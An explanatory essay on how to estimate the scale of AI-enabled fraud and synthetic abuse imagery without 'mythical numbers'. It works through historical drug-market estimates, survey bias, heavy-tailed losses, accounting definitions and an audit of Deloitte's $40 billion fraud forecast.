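# How to estimate the scale of AI-enabled fraud, scams and synthetic abuse imagery without mythical numbers

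## What a mythical number is and why hidden markets produce them

AI-enabled crime covers offences in which the offender uses artificial intelligence at any stage, such as cloning a voice for a phone call, writing a scam message with a language model, or swapping a face onto a pornographic picture. It includes fraud, where the victim loses money, and synthetic abuse imagery, which means sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent, made or altered with AI. Governments, banks and newspapers want to know the scale of these crimes, but nobody can simply count them because offenders hide and many victims stay silent.

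Criminologists and economists have had the same difficulty with drugs, gambling and theft, and several of the best-known figures in those fields turned out to have almost no basis. A mythical number is a figure with no sound derivation that persists because people find it useful and repeat it. Max Singer, a founder of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, introduced the phrase in a 1971 essay. The statistician Edward Tufte (2006) reprinted the whole essay in *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, after years of putting it first on his students' reading list at Princeton and Yale.

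### The heroin calculation

When Singer wrote, the accepted view was that heroin addicts stole between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of property a year in New York City, and committed about half of the city's property crime. RAND, the policy research organisation, used estimates of this kind, and so did the Attorney General of the United States. The "half" went back to a police official. The billions came from a short multiplication:

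100,000 addicts × $30 a day × 365 days = about $1.1 billion a year spent on heroin

$1.1 billion × 4 = about $4.4 billion of stolen goods

The factor of four is there because an addict has to sell the goods to a fence, a dealer in stolen property, who pays a quarter of their value or less.

Every step sounds reasonable, but the calculation multiplies four uncertain inputs (the number of addicts, the daily habit, the days of use and the fence's discount), so their errors compound. If each input is 50% too high, the answer is about five times the true figure. Singer gave several reasons the estimate was too high. Addicts who live by crime typically spend a quarter or more of their time in jail. Some of what they steal is cash, which needs no fence. Many pay for heroin by dealing it or through prostitution. Even after generous allowances for these, a calculation that started from 100,000 addicts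 and their habits still came to about $1 billion.

So Singer asked how much property thieves of all kinds took in New York in a year, since addicts could not have stolen more than that. To his surprise, no one had an estimate they trusted. Officially reported theft came to about $300 million, a third of it cars, which addicts rarely took. But shops did not normally report shoplifting, so the official total was not a reliable upper limit. Singer instead estimated one from ordinary facts about the city.

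| Kind of theft | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1% of $15 billion in retail sales | $150 million |
| Burglary | One in five of 2.5 million households, $200 each | $100 million |
| Robbery of persons | 800,000 robberies, $100 each | $80 million |

(The last row of the reprint is missing a zero and reads $8 million.) The total is roughly $300 million, which assumes addicts committed every shoplifting, burglary and mugging in the city. Singer thought $250 million was a better estimate, though perhaps still too high. That is about a tenth of the figure then in common use.

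With his burglary and robbery estimates unchanged, the old figure of $2 billion in theft would require shoplifters to have stolen goods worth about 12% of the city's retail sales, including sales of cars and carpets. Shops' losses from all causes, including theft by staff, were around 2%.

Singer's inputs were guesses too, and he said so. He wanted an estimate that was very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, and a conclusion that would hold even if the estimate was off by a factor of two. That modest standard let him rule out the billions without establishing the true figure. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, who had full access to the government's drug data and no stake in the answer, were less confident that anyone could establish that figure. Edward Jay Epstein's *Agency of Fear* quotes their finding that the value of addicts' property crime was "not known to within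 a factor of four or five."

The ceiling on theft also put a rough ceiling on the number of addicts, since most street addicts bought heroin at retail and paid for it mainly by stealing. Singer put the number nearer 70,000 than 100,000 and checked this against other data. Between 14,000 and 17,000 addicts were in prison or compulsory treatment, and addicts spent a quarter to a third of their time there, so multiplying by three or four gives a total of 42,000 to 68,000. He then tested the popular higher figure of 200,000. About a fifth of the city's addicts were Black men aged 16 to 25, and the city had around 140,000 men in that group, so a total of 200,000 would mean that nearly one in three of them was addicted to heroin.

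### Why the wrong figures last

The numbers stayed in use after Singer's essay. Thirteen years later, in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, the economist Peter Reuter (1984) reviewed the official estimates of heroin addicts and their crimes and found the same contradiction. If the estimates were right, addicts committed more of certain property crimes than were committed in total. *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* (Aziani, 2026) reports that by the early 1970s government agencies had settled on an estimate of 200,000 addicts in New York alone, the number Singer had found implausible.

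Reuter's explanation turns on who gains. Legislators and the public expect a government to know how big its drug problem is, so agencies produce a figure whether or not they know. A large number helps an agency that is asking Congress for money for treatment or enforcement. A correct number helps almost nobody, and few scholars at the time took a systematic interest in the question. As Reuter put it, in a passage that Spillane (2015), in *The Forgotten Drug War*, quotes, there was "strong interest in keeping the number high and none in keeping it correct." (Reuter himself put most weight on a further cause, that the figures had little effect on policy either way.)

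A mythical number can arise without anyone lying. In the early 1950s a US Senate inquiry into organised crime, the Kefauver Committee, wanted a figure for illegal gambling. The California Crime Commission offered $12 billion a year and a Chicago crime expert offered $30 billion. The committee's staff had no real idea, as one of them later admitted, and picked $20 billion to balance the two. An estimate of the number of American drug addicts had a similar origin. In 1918 a Treasury committee surveyed doctors and pharmacists about the addicts they were treating. Only 30% of the doctors replied, reporting 73,000 patients. The committee assumed that the other doctors treated addicts at the same rate, which gave 238,000, and then raised the figure to one million to allow for addicts outside treatment. Spillane finds no clear evidence for that increase. It looks like a rough compromise between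 750,000 from the Public Health Service and 1.5 million from the tax authorities. Representative Henry Rainey, who headed the committee and was sponsoring tougher drug laws, had been giving "one million" to the newspapers for months before the report came out. The historian David Courtwright later put the maximum at about 300,000.

A legal duty to publish can produce mythical numbers, just as ambition can. US law required the State Department to estimate foreign drug production every year. Reuter (1994), in *The organization and measurement of the international drug trade*, examined the estimates for Mexican marijuana, which jumped from 5,700 tons for 1988 to 47,000 tons for 1989 because the department had changed its method. Even after a very generous allowance of 12,000 tons for seizures, Mexican smokers and exports to Europe, 35,000 tons were left for the United States. A very heavy user,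 smoking three one-gram joints a day on 333 days, smokes about one kilogram a year. Using up the 35,000 tons would have taken 35 million such users, about half of all Americans aged 12 to 35 and about ten times the reasonable estimates of heavy users. Later editions cut the 1989 figure to 30,200 tons and put 1993 at 6,280, but nobody seriously believed that Mexican farmers had cut their output by four fifths in four years.

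Hidden markets are especially prone to mythical numbers because they lack records against which an estimate can be checked. In a legal trade, customs declarations, tax returns and company accounts are kept for other reasons, and a figure ten times too high would soon be found to conflict with them. Heroin has no such records, so an estimate goes unchecked unless someone constructs a check, as Singer did. Buyers can't help much either. Reuter and Greenfield observe in *Measuring Global Drug Markets* (2001) that a drug user can report what he paid for some white powder but does not know, even after taking it, whether it was 30% or 70% pure.

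### The $500 billion drug trade

Reuter and Greenfield examined a larger figure than Singer's, the United Nations estimate that world trade in illicit drugs was worth $300 billion to $500 billion a year, which few people had challenged. They estimated the true value, as economists measure trade, at $20 billion to $25 billion.

Analysts at the UN's drug control programme published the derivation of the UN figure in *Economic and Social Consequences of Drug Abuse and Illicit Trafficking* (1998). For heroin, they started with 4,970 tons of opium, subtracted local consumption and seizures, converted the rest at ten tons of opium to one of heroin, and allowed for dilution before street sale. This left 712 tons of powder, worth $107 billion at an assumed average of $150 a gram. Cocaine came to $117 billion, marijuana to $62 billion and hashish to $13 billion. They added a fifth, $60 billion, for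 synthetic drugs and reached $359 billion, which they rounded up to $400 billion because they considered some of the parts conservative. The total depended heavily on the assumed price. In the same table, the four plant drugs came to $85 billion at the lowest American retail prices and $1,006 billion at the highest.

The analysts valued all the world's heroin at close to rich-country prices, although about three quarters of it went to users in poor Asian countries who paid much less. They acknowledged in their notes that consumption in developing countries hardly affects the total because prices there are low, yet they priced every gram of heroin at $150. If, for illustration, three quarters of the heroin sold at a tenth of that price, the $107 billion estimate would fall to about $35 billion.

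The second fault matters more for anyone reading crime statistics. The $400 billion was what consumers pay, but the UN analysts compared it with international trade figures, which record what goods are worth when they cross a border. This put drugs at 8% of world trade, ahead of motor vehicles and nearly three times iron and steel. Mixing the two kinds of value would be a moderate error for most goods, but it is an enormous one for drugs because nearly all of their price is added after they cross the border. Reuter's 1994 paper gives the 1992 prices of cocaine per kilogram.

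| Stage | Price | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf, Peru | $650 | 0.3% |
| Export, Colombia | $1,050 | 0.6% |
| Import, Miami | $23,000 | 12% |
| Wholesale by the kilogram, Chicago | $33,000 | 18% |
| Wholesale by the ounce, Chicago | $52,000 | 28% |
| Retail, Chicago | $188,000 | 100% |

A trade statistician who could see that kilogram would record it at $1,050 leaving Colombia, or $23,000 arriving in Miami. The remaining $165,000 is real income for dealers inside the United States, but it isn't international trade. Most of it goes to people at the bottom who sell a few grams a week and charge for the risk of being imprisoned or shot. Using the corrected figure, Reuter and Greenfield found that the drug trade was about a fifth the size of the trade in iron and steel.

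Later estimates separated the stages of the drug trade. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime valued the world illicit drug market for 2003 at $13 billion at production, $94 billion wholesale and $322 billion retail, in a passage that Drug Policy Facts reproduces in *UN Estimate of Value of Illicit Drug Market*. In its *World Drug Report 2005*, the office used the retail figure to convey the scale of the problem. RAND researchers then rebuilt the estimate from the number of users and what they consume. RAND's *Estimating the size of the global drug market* puts Colombia's cocaine exports at no more than €10 billion a year, and worldwide spending on cannabis at close to half the earlier figure of about €125 billion.

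The three UN values for 2003 measure different things, and none of them is false. A writer who uses one without regard to what it measures can be off by a factor of 25.

### Dark figures, bias and heavy tails

Criminologists call crimes that never enter any official record the dark figure. Singer ran into it with shoplifting. If the dark figure were a fixed share of all crime, one could scale up the records by a constant factor, but the share changes. When a city hires more police, for instance, victims may think a report is more likely to get results, so more of them come forward. Levitt, in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, estimated that each additional officer was associated with roughly five more recorded serious crimes that would previously have gone unreported. Recorded crime therefore rises a little in a city that has hired officers, even if offenders behave exactly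 as before.

Surveys get around the records by asking people directly, and they bring two kinds of error that are easy to run together. Sampling error is the luck of the draw. Suppose 5% of adults lost money to a scam last year and a pollster asks 1,000 adults chosen at random. She will probably not find exactly 50 victims. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, which for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is approximately

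*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 50 victims in 1,000, the interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%, and with 500 in 10,000 it narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4%. The 95% means that if many pollsters repeated the survey and each computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the true share.

That promise holds only if the sample is random and people answer truthfully. Bias is error in the same direction every time, and a larger sample does nothing to reduce it. If half the victims are too embarrassed to admit it, the pollster with 10,000 respondents will find about 2.5% and report an interval of 2.2% to 2.8%, which excludes the true figure. The Treasury's 1918 survey was probably biased, since doctors who were treating addicts had more reason to return the form than doctors who had none. Household surveys of heroin use err in the other direction, because heavy users are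 hard to reach and have good reason to lie. RAND's estimate of frequent users in the United States, as *Reason* reported, was much higher than the national survey's. Reuter and colleagues (2021), writing in *Addiction*, wanted journals to make researchers defend any general survey used to measure rare, stigmatised drug use. The margin of error on a crime figure covers only sampling error, which in hidden markets is often smaller than the bias.

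The last idea is the heavy tail, a distribution in which a few very large cases make up most of the total. Fraud losses often follow this pattern. For example, of 1,000 victims, 990 might lose $500 each, nine might lose $20,000 each, and one, a company, might lose $5 million. The total is $5.7 million, and the company accounts for 88% of it. Suppose a researcher who can't see all the losses draws 100 of these victims at random and multiplies their losses by ten. Nine times out of ten, the sample misses the company and the estimate is near $0.7 million, about an eighth of the true total. One time in ten, the sample includes the company and the estimate is about $51 million, about nine times the true total. No sample gives an estimate near $5.7 million. No victim lost anything close to the average of about $5,700, and the confidence interval above, which works well for shares, can be badly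 wrong for totals of this kind. Singer faced a milder version of this problem with burglary. He set aside the few burglars who took far more than $200 because they were rare and often professionals who weren't addicts, but setting aside the rare cases in fraud would leave out most of the money.

### Why AI-enabled crime invites the same fault

AI-enabled fraud and abuse imagery have most of what made heroin statistics go wrong, and some difficulties that heroin never had.

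AI-enabled fraud and synthetic abuse imagery are new, so there is no long series to check a fresh estimate against, and record-keeping lags behind the crime. Until a police force or bank adds a question about AI to its complaint form, its count of AI cases is close to zero. In the year it adds the question, the count jumps even if offending hasn't changed. Small starting numbers also produce very high growth rates. A rise from 10 recorded cases to 300 is an increase of 2,900%, and a headline can give the percentage without mentioning the 10.

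Victims often cannot tell whether AI was used. A shopkeeper robbed in 1971 knew he had been robbed, even if he didn't know whether the robber was an addict. Someone who wires money after a call from a son in trouble may never learn whether the voice came from a machine or a good mimic. A fluent scam email offers even fewer clues. Victims can also blame AI when none was used, since being fooled by advanced technology is less humiliating than being fooled by a stranger with a script. Victims can therefore err in either direction, and surveying more of them won't cancel the errors. People depicted in synthetic imagery may not know it exists, in which case they can't report it or mention it in a survey.

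Many of the published figures come from companies that sell deepfake detection, identity checks or staff training. Reuter's account of the drug agencies applies to them almost unchanged, because a large number helps sell the product and a smaller, better one does not. The companies may be honestly counting what their own systems flagged. But a fraud-detection firm's customers are not a random sample of businesses, since they are likely to be the ones criminals were already targeting. Applying their attack rate to a whole economy repeats the Treasury's mistake with the doctors who replied. Banks and online platforms hold better data, but each fraud they disclose may drive away customers or bring in a regulator, so the public hears mostly from companies that benefit from high figures.

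## Deciding what exactly to count

Two figures for AI-enabled fraud published in 2026 differ by a factor of more than twenty. An expert's comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, put AI financial scams at over $20 billion a year. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a tally of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists losses of $893 million from complaints that mention AI and $20.9 billion from internet crime of all kinds.

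Both figures could be right. The expert may have meant all money stolen worldwide, reported or not, in any scam that involved AI. The FBI counted what people reported to one American agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crimes is limited, so a reader can't resolve the difference by looking up a better number. An estimator has to decide what to count before choosing a method.

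### Sales, tools and thefts

The phrase "AI-enabled illicit market" covers activities that have little in common economically. Some sellers offer what the AI produces, such as synthetic abuse imagery or the fake nudes that "nudify" sites and apps make from photographs of clothed people. Other sellers supply offenders, for example by renting out voice-cloning software or chatbots without safeguards. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime* guidance describes a wider version of this trade in Britain, in which low-skilled offenders buy tools and expertise on criminal marketplaces. In a scam, the victim buys nothing. A grandmother who wires $9,000 to a caller posing as her grandson is the victim of a theft, however much the thief spent on software.

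Whether a crime is a sale or a theft affects what evidence exists. An estimator can multiply the price of a sale by the number of buyers, but neither party has a reason to call the police. A theft has no price, but its victim may come forward. Abuse imagery fits neither pattern well, because the person depicted is a victim but not a party to any sale, and much of the harm involves no sale at all. A schoolboy who makes nude pictures of a classmate with a free app earns nothing, so an estimate of revenue will miss him. Even when there are sales, revenue can be a poor measure of harm. *Illegal markets*, the introduction to a collection of papers on nine such trades, gives the example of poaching, where the loss of an endangered species can far exceed the poachers' revenue.

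Writers often put all of this under one heading. Burton (2025), in *AI and Serious Online Crime*, groups financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams as "AI-enabled crime", which is reasonable in a report meant to help British police prepare. The grouping becomes a problem only when someone wants a total. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, the report of a 2025 workshop, lists cases involving tens of millions of pounds beside cases involving thousands of criminal images, and pounds and images can't be added together.

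### What a national accountant would record

National accountants, the statisticians who compute gross domestic product (GDP), need a precise line between a sale and a theft. Under international rules, they record an illegal activity if both sides agree to it, which excludes theft. The European Commission's *Handbook on the compilation of statistics on illegal economic activities* (2018) explains that EU countries therefore count illegal drugs, prostitution, and smuggled alcohol and tobacco in GDP. A United Nations advisory group agreed that theft is not a transaction, and its members strongly favoured recording extortion payments as an "other change in the volume of assets", the same broad class as losses from natural disasters. An IMF draft of the newest balance-of-payments manual keeps mutual agreement as the test.

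Under these rules, a subscription to a nudify service counts as output, money a blackmailer extracts with a fake nude is something like flood damage, and money lost to a voice-cloning scam is not output. So a headline that calls scam losses an "industry" worth billions, or ranks them beside countries' GDP, compares losses with output, which are different kinds of quantity.

Soloveichik, an economist at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes US GDP, worked out what it would take to add illegal sales to the national accounts in *Including Illegal Market Activity in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2021). She estimated that consumers spent $153 billion on illegal drugs, $11 billion on illegal gambling and $4 billion on illegal prostitution in 2017. Converting that spending to GDP took several more steps.

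Gambling can be counted net of winnings, so someone who buys $100 of lottery tickets and wins $50 has consumed $50 of gambling. Fraud losses also need to be counted net, because many investment scams pay small early "profits" to win trust. The victim's loss is the money sent minus the money returned.

Soloveichik also subtracted inputs and imports. She assumed that prostitutes and illegal gambling operators spend a quarter of their revenue on goods and services from other businesses. Most of what Americans pay for drugs stays in GDP, because dealers inside the country add most of the price. Spending on illegal gambling websites adds little, because most of them are foreign. Suppose Americans pay $10 million to a nudify service that spends $3 million on rented computers. If the operator is American, the service adds $7 million to GDP, because the other $3 million is the computer company's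 output. If the operator is abroad, the $10 million is an import and the service adds nothing, though the people in the pictures suffer the same harm.

A strict definition doesn't supply data, however. There is no official data series on prostitution, so Soloveichik multiplied arrests of women by average pay in legal personal-care work, assumed that men made up a fixed fifth of prostitutes, and tied the result to a 1983 tax-authority study. If police lost interest in prostitution and made fewer arrests, the estimate would fall even if the trade hadn't changed. The bureau has kept illegal activity out of official GDP, partly because source data is hard to find.

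### Three meanings of "AI-enabled"

British prosecutors separate cyber-dependent crime, such as hacking, which offenders can commit only with computers, from cyber-enabled crime, such as fraud, which computers merely extend. A similar split works for AI, with one more category for the size of the effect:

- A crime is **AI-involved** if the offender used AI somewhere in it, whether or not it mattered.
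- A crime is **AI-dependent** if the offender could not have committed it in that form without AI.
- **AI-added harm** is the harm that would not have happened had AI been unavailable to offenders.

The first two sort crimes into groups. The third, AI-added harm, is the difference between the harm that occurs and the harm that would have occurred without AI, so nobody can observe it directly. A later section covers ways to estimate it. All three concern people who use AI against other people. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) treats attacks on AI systems as a separate kind of crime.

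| Case | AI-involved? | AI-dependent? | AI-added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress call in a relative's cloned voice | Yes | Yes, if the "form" includes the copied voice | What the call took beyond what an ordinary impostor would have taken |
| Romance scam with machine-written messages | Yes | No | Anything from nothing to most of the loss |
| Fake "AI trading bot" with no AI in it | No | No | None |
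| Spam email translated by AI | Yes | No | Usually close to nothing |

Whether a distress call counts as AI-dependent depends on how narrowly "form" is defined. Callers were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning, relying on tears and a bad line. The scam in general therefore does not depend on AI, but a call in a particular grandchild's voice nearly always does. An estimator who labels every such call AI-dependent and attributes all the losses to AI ignores that some of these scams could have succeeded without it.

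For the romance scam, suppose a gang's ten workers can each keep up 20 conversations, and 2% of the 200 targets pay $10,000 on average. The gang takes $40,000. With software drafting the replies, each worker handles 100 conversations, but the extra targets are less promising and only 1% of all targets pay, so ten victims lose $100,000. The AI-involved loss is $100,000 and the AI-added loss is $60,000. The AI-added loss is lower still if some of the extra victims would have lost their money to a rival gang. It is hard to know what offenders can manage without AI. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which tested chatbots on romance and CEO scams, considered how much technical skill each scam demands of an offender without AI.

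The trading bot is the case most likely to end up in the wrong column. Its victims will mention AI when they complain, and the FBI labels any complaint that refers to AI as "AI Related". Some victims may have invested only because the pitch promised AI, which is a real effect of AI's reputation. But the offenders used no AI, so denying them access to it would have prevented nothing. If they advertised the bot with a synthetic video of a celebrity, the answer in the first column changes to yes.

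Translation raises the question of what counts as AI. Ordinary translation software has used neural networks for about a decade, so a definition that includes it will count a great deal of spam that predates concern about AI crime. A definition limited to generative AI will miss some of the same emails. Under either definition, the translation adds little harm if the spammer could have found another translator, though it may add more in a language that few fraudsters could write before.

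As AI spreads through ordinary office software, the count of AI-involved crime will approach the count of all crime. Something similar happened with cybercrime. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues noted that Britain was about to move all welfare claims online, which would turn roughly £1.2 billion of benefit fraud a year into a kind of cybercrime, though the fraud itself would be the same. They estimated, very roughly, that tax fraud cost $125 billion a year worldwide and the phishing of bank customers $320 million. The decision whether to count tax fraud as cybercrime therefore affected the total more than any measurement could.

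### Choosing the unit

Incidents are the easiest thing to count, but the count is the least stable because it depends on convention. If one offender sends a million emails, that could be one incident or a million. A count of victims is more stable, but it can't be read directly from the number of complaints, because the FBI cautions that some people file more than once. One person can also be the victim of several crimes. Someone who loses $50,000 to a fake investment may then lose $5,000 to a fake firm that offers to recover the money. The FBI's figure for recovery scams, $1.4 billion, may include losses from the earlier scams.

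Measuring crimes by money lost puts very different kinds on one scale, but it makes those that take little money look minor. In 2025 under-20s sent the FBI 11,316 submissions about sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to release sexual pictures. That equals over a third of the number of complaints from their age group, but the losses were $1.3 million, which is about $115 a submission and 2% of the money the group reported losing. A police force that assigned staff by dollars lost would almost ignore this crime, whose victims are often terrified children.

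Some researchers have tried to put a monetary value on distress. In British government figures from 2005, which Anderson and colleagues cite, the typical robber took £109, while health care, lost output and distress cost £4,542. Distress made up two thirds of that cost, so the total depends largely on how the analyst values it. For synthetic abuse imagery, it is usually more honest to count people or pictures than to estimate a cost. The choice between those two also matters, because an offender can generate thousands of images of one child in an evening. The number of images may therefore multiply while the number of children stays the same.

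For any of these units, the estimator must also choose between a total and a rate. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value in seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. A bank's finance director could correctly conclude from the total that fraud had worsened, while a customer worried about using her card could correctly conclude from the rate that it had eased slightly.

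### Counting each loss once

The 2012 paper began with a figure that few people believed. A security company, Detica, had estimated for the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, £21 billion of it borne by companies, supposedly through espionage and stolen business secrets. The chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, and his colleagues what anyone really knew. They sorted the money into four categories:

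- Criminal revenue is what offenders take in, before their expenses.
- Direct losses are what victims suffer from a particular crime, including stolen money and time spent repairing accounts.
- Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists, such as the business a bank loses when customers stop trusting its website.
- Defence costs are what everyone spends on prevention, including filters, fraud teams and police.

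To find what a crime costs society, Anderson and colleagues add the victims' direct losses to the indirect losses and the spending on defence. Criminal revenue stays out of the sum, because most of it is the victims' money seen from the other side. Take a gang that uses cloned voices to rob bank customers, with invented figures:

| Item | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Money stolen from customers | $1,000,000 | Direct loss |
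| Customers' time sorting out accounts | $100,000 | Direct loss |
| Extra branch staff for customers who give up phone banking | $200,000 | Indirect loss |
| Software to detect cloned voices | $300,000 | Defence cost |
| The gang's takings | $1,000,000 | Criminal revenue |
| The voice-cloning seller's takings, paid by the gang | $50,000 | Criminal revenue |

The cost to society is $1.6 million. Adding up the whole column gives $2.65 million, because it counts the stolen $1 million twice and counts a third time the $50,000 that the gang paid its tool supplier. Adding a $400,000 refund from the bank would bring the total to more than $3 million, although the refund only moves part of the loss from customers to the bank. The $50,000 does belong in an estimate of the supplier's business, which is one reason to keep the trade in tools separate from the scams.

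Counting the categories separately also shows where the money goes. Anderson and colleagues reported that the botnet (a network of hijacked computers) behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion keeping spam out. They concluded that governments should spend less on protection and more on catching offenders, and reached the same view in 2019. A single figure for "the cost of spam" would have hidden this imbalance. Spending on deepfake detection could also come to far exceed what offenders earn, and an estimate that included it would then rise whenever detection companies sold more.

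Anderson and colleagues declined to total their table because some rows were extremely rough and they expected readers to quote the sum without the caveats. *Net Losses*, a less cautious report by the security company McAfee and the Washington think tank CSIS, put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $375 billion to $575 billion a year by combining direct and indirect costs, including lost intellectual property and missed opportunities.

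The framework's definition of direct loss includes distress, but Anderson and colleagues generally left distress out because it is hard to measure. This omission matters more for abuse imagery than for fraud. Applying their method to synthetic abuse imagery without including distress will produce a cost estimate close to zero.

### A checklist

What to count depends mostly on the decision the estimate will inform. A police force planning how many officers to train in spotting synthetic media needs to know how many crimes involve AI. A government considering restrictions on voice-cloning software needs to know how much harm AI adds, since a restriction can't prevent losses that impostors would have caused anyway. A regulator deciding whether banks should refund scam victims may not need to know whether AI was involved.

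Estimates often get place and period wrong, even though both look simple to define. The caller, the victim, the victim's bank and the software company may be in four countries, and each country could count the crime as its own. A romance scam may start in one year, take most of the money in the next and be reported to the police in a third. The table shows the checklist filled in for two decisions.

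| Item | Restricting voice-cloning software | Banning nudify services |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Should sellers have to check that the speaker consents? | Should running such a service be a crime? |
| Unit | Victim loss, net of money returned | People depicted without consent, with operators' revenue reported separately |
| Place | Victims living in the country, wherever the caller is | People depicted who live in the country, wherever the service runs |
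| Period | Payments made in a calendar year | Images made in a calendar year, whenever they came to light |
| Definition of AI | AI-added harm from synthetic voices, excluding human mimics | AI-involved, limited to images that software generated or altered to show nudity |

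## Checking a published figure before using it

Few people who need a number for AI-enabled crime will build one. They will look for a figure that somebody else has published, and the checklist is as useful for reading that figure as for planning a new one. An audit usually takes a few hours and needs nothing beyond a calculator. The steps, in order:

1. Find the first source. Follow the citations back until somebody reports counting or calculating something. If the trail ends at a bare assertion, stop there, because repetition by respectable bodies can't supply the missing derivation.
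2. Read what that source measured: the unit, the place, the period and the definition of AI.
3. Separate measurement from forecast. A figure published before the end of the year it describes is at least partly a forecast, and the passing of the year does not turn it into a count.
4. Redo the arithmetic, including growth rates, sums and currency conversions.
5. Ask who gains from a large figure. The answer suggests which way a mistake is likely to run, but it doesn't prove that there is one.
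6. Compare later versions with the first, looking for a change of unit, place, year or certainty.

The fourth step most often calls for the yearly growth rate implied by two figures:

yearly growth = (last figure ÷ first figure)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

### Deloitte's $40 billion

In May 2024 a research centre at Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, predicted that generative AI could enable fraud losses of $40 billion in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Most people who quote the forecast name Deloitte, so the original source is easy to find, but it takes longer to work out what the $12.3 billion measures.

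In its note on method, Deloitte mentions the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks. The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* puts total reported losses at $12.5 billion and lists losses for 26 types of crime. Those 26 losses add up to $12.347 billion, so Deloitte almost certainly started from their sum. None of the 26 types is specific to AI. Investment scams ($4.57 billion) and business email compromise ($2.95 billion), in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier by email, make up 61% of the money. The list also includes data breaches, ransomware and threats of violence, which most people wouldn't call fraud. The description "in the United States" is only roughly right, since 288,355 of that year's complaints came from Britain.

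The starting figure is therefore everything that people reported to one agency, whether or not AI played any part. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that the $893 million was the FBI's first loss figure for AI. The $40 billion must also be a total for all fraud, with generative AI speeding its growth. If losses without AI grew by 20% a year, for example, they would reach $25.5 billion in 2027, and AI would add about $14.5 billion. Deloitte published no estimate of losses without AI.

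The 2023 figure is a measurement, at least of complaints, and the 2027 figure is a forecast. To make the forecast, Deloitte's staff gave each of the 26 crime types a "generative AI fraud risk" score and assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Using expert judgement is acceptable when data is scarce, but Deloitte's article includes neither the scores nor the growth rates, so an outsider can't tell which judgements produce the result or which now look wrong.

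Most retellings also give only the highest of the three scenarios, $40 billion. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, gives the base case as $30 billion, and Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* puts the conservative case at about $22 billion.

The growth rate is also slightly off. Going from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in four years takes 34% growth a year, but Deloitte states 32%, which would give $37.3 billion. Deloitte may have rounded $37 billion up to $40 billion. It is more useful to compare the forecast with what has happened since. Reported losses from all internet crime rose to $16.6 billion in 2024, according to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, and to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

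| Deloitte's scenario | Losses in 2027 | Yearly growth from 2023 | Yearly growth still needed after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $22 billion | 16% | 3% |
| Base | $30 billion | 25% | 20% |
| Aggressive | $40 billion | 34% | 38% |

Losses grew by 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Two more years at those rates would bring the total to between $33 billion and $37 billion, so it could come close to Deloitte's $40 billion in 2027. That wouldn't show that Deloitte was right, because the total can grow that fast for reasons other than AI. Reported losses from investment scams more than doubled from $1.5 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month before the end of 2022. The total also rises when more victims come forward, and the number of complaints went up by 17% in 2025.

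A better test is to look at the kinds of fraud that AI should help most. Deloitte singled out business email compromise, estimating that AI-driven email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. To reach that figure, reported losses from this type of fraud would have to grow by 41% a year from 2023. In 2024 they fell by 6%, to $2.77 billion. One year is limited evidence, and companies may report less than they lose, but this fall is stronger evidence against the forecast than any change in total fraud losses could be for it.

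Deloitte stands to gain from the forecast because it sells advice to banks. In the same article, it urges them to hire and train staff, work with outside technology providers and "step up their investments" against fraud. Deloitte (2024) repeated the forecast that September in a post with tips on managing fraud risk. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it may help explain why the article opens with the highest scenario.

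In a later Deloitte forecast, US losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion in an aggressive scenario. That is growth of 16% or 22% a year, compared with 25% and 34% in the earlier forecast. The two forecasts cover different quantities, so they don't strictly conflict, but it is odd that growth is slower for the kind of fraud that cloned voices and fake video should help most with.

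### How the base became deepfake fraud

Quartz reported the forecast as one of "U.S. banking losses from fraud", although the FBI's total includes much money that no bank lost. Later descriptions applied the AI label to the base figure as well as the forecast. *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*, marketing material from DuckDuckGoose, a company that sells deepfake detection, gives $12.3 billion as the 2023 level of "deepfake-enabled financial crime". (A deepfake is synthetic video, audio or imagery that imitates a real person.) *Deepfake Fraud Could Cost U.S. $40B by 2027, Deloitte Warns*, from AI CERTs, a company that sells training certificates, lists "$12.3B lost to Deepfake Fraud in 2023". Three lines down, the same list gives the FBI's count of AI complaints for 2025, whose losses come to about 7% of $12.3 billion.

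AI CERTs also credits Deloitte with using Monte Carlo simulations, which run a calculation thousands of times with randomly varied inputs to see how much the results differ. Deloitte doesn't mention them in its note on method. Each time someone repeats a detail like this, the forecast looks more rigorous.

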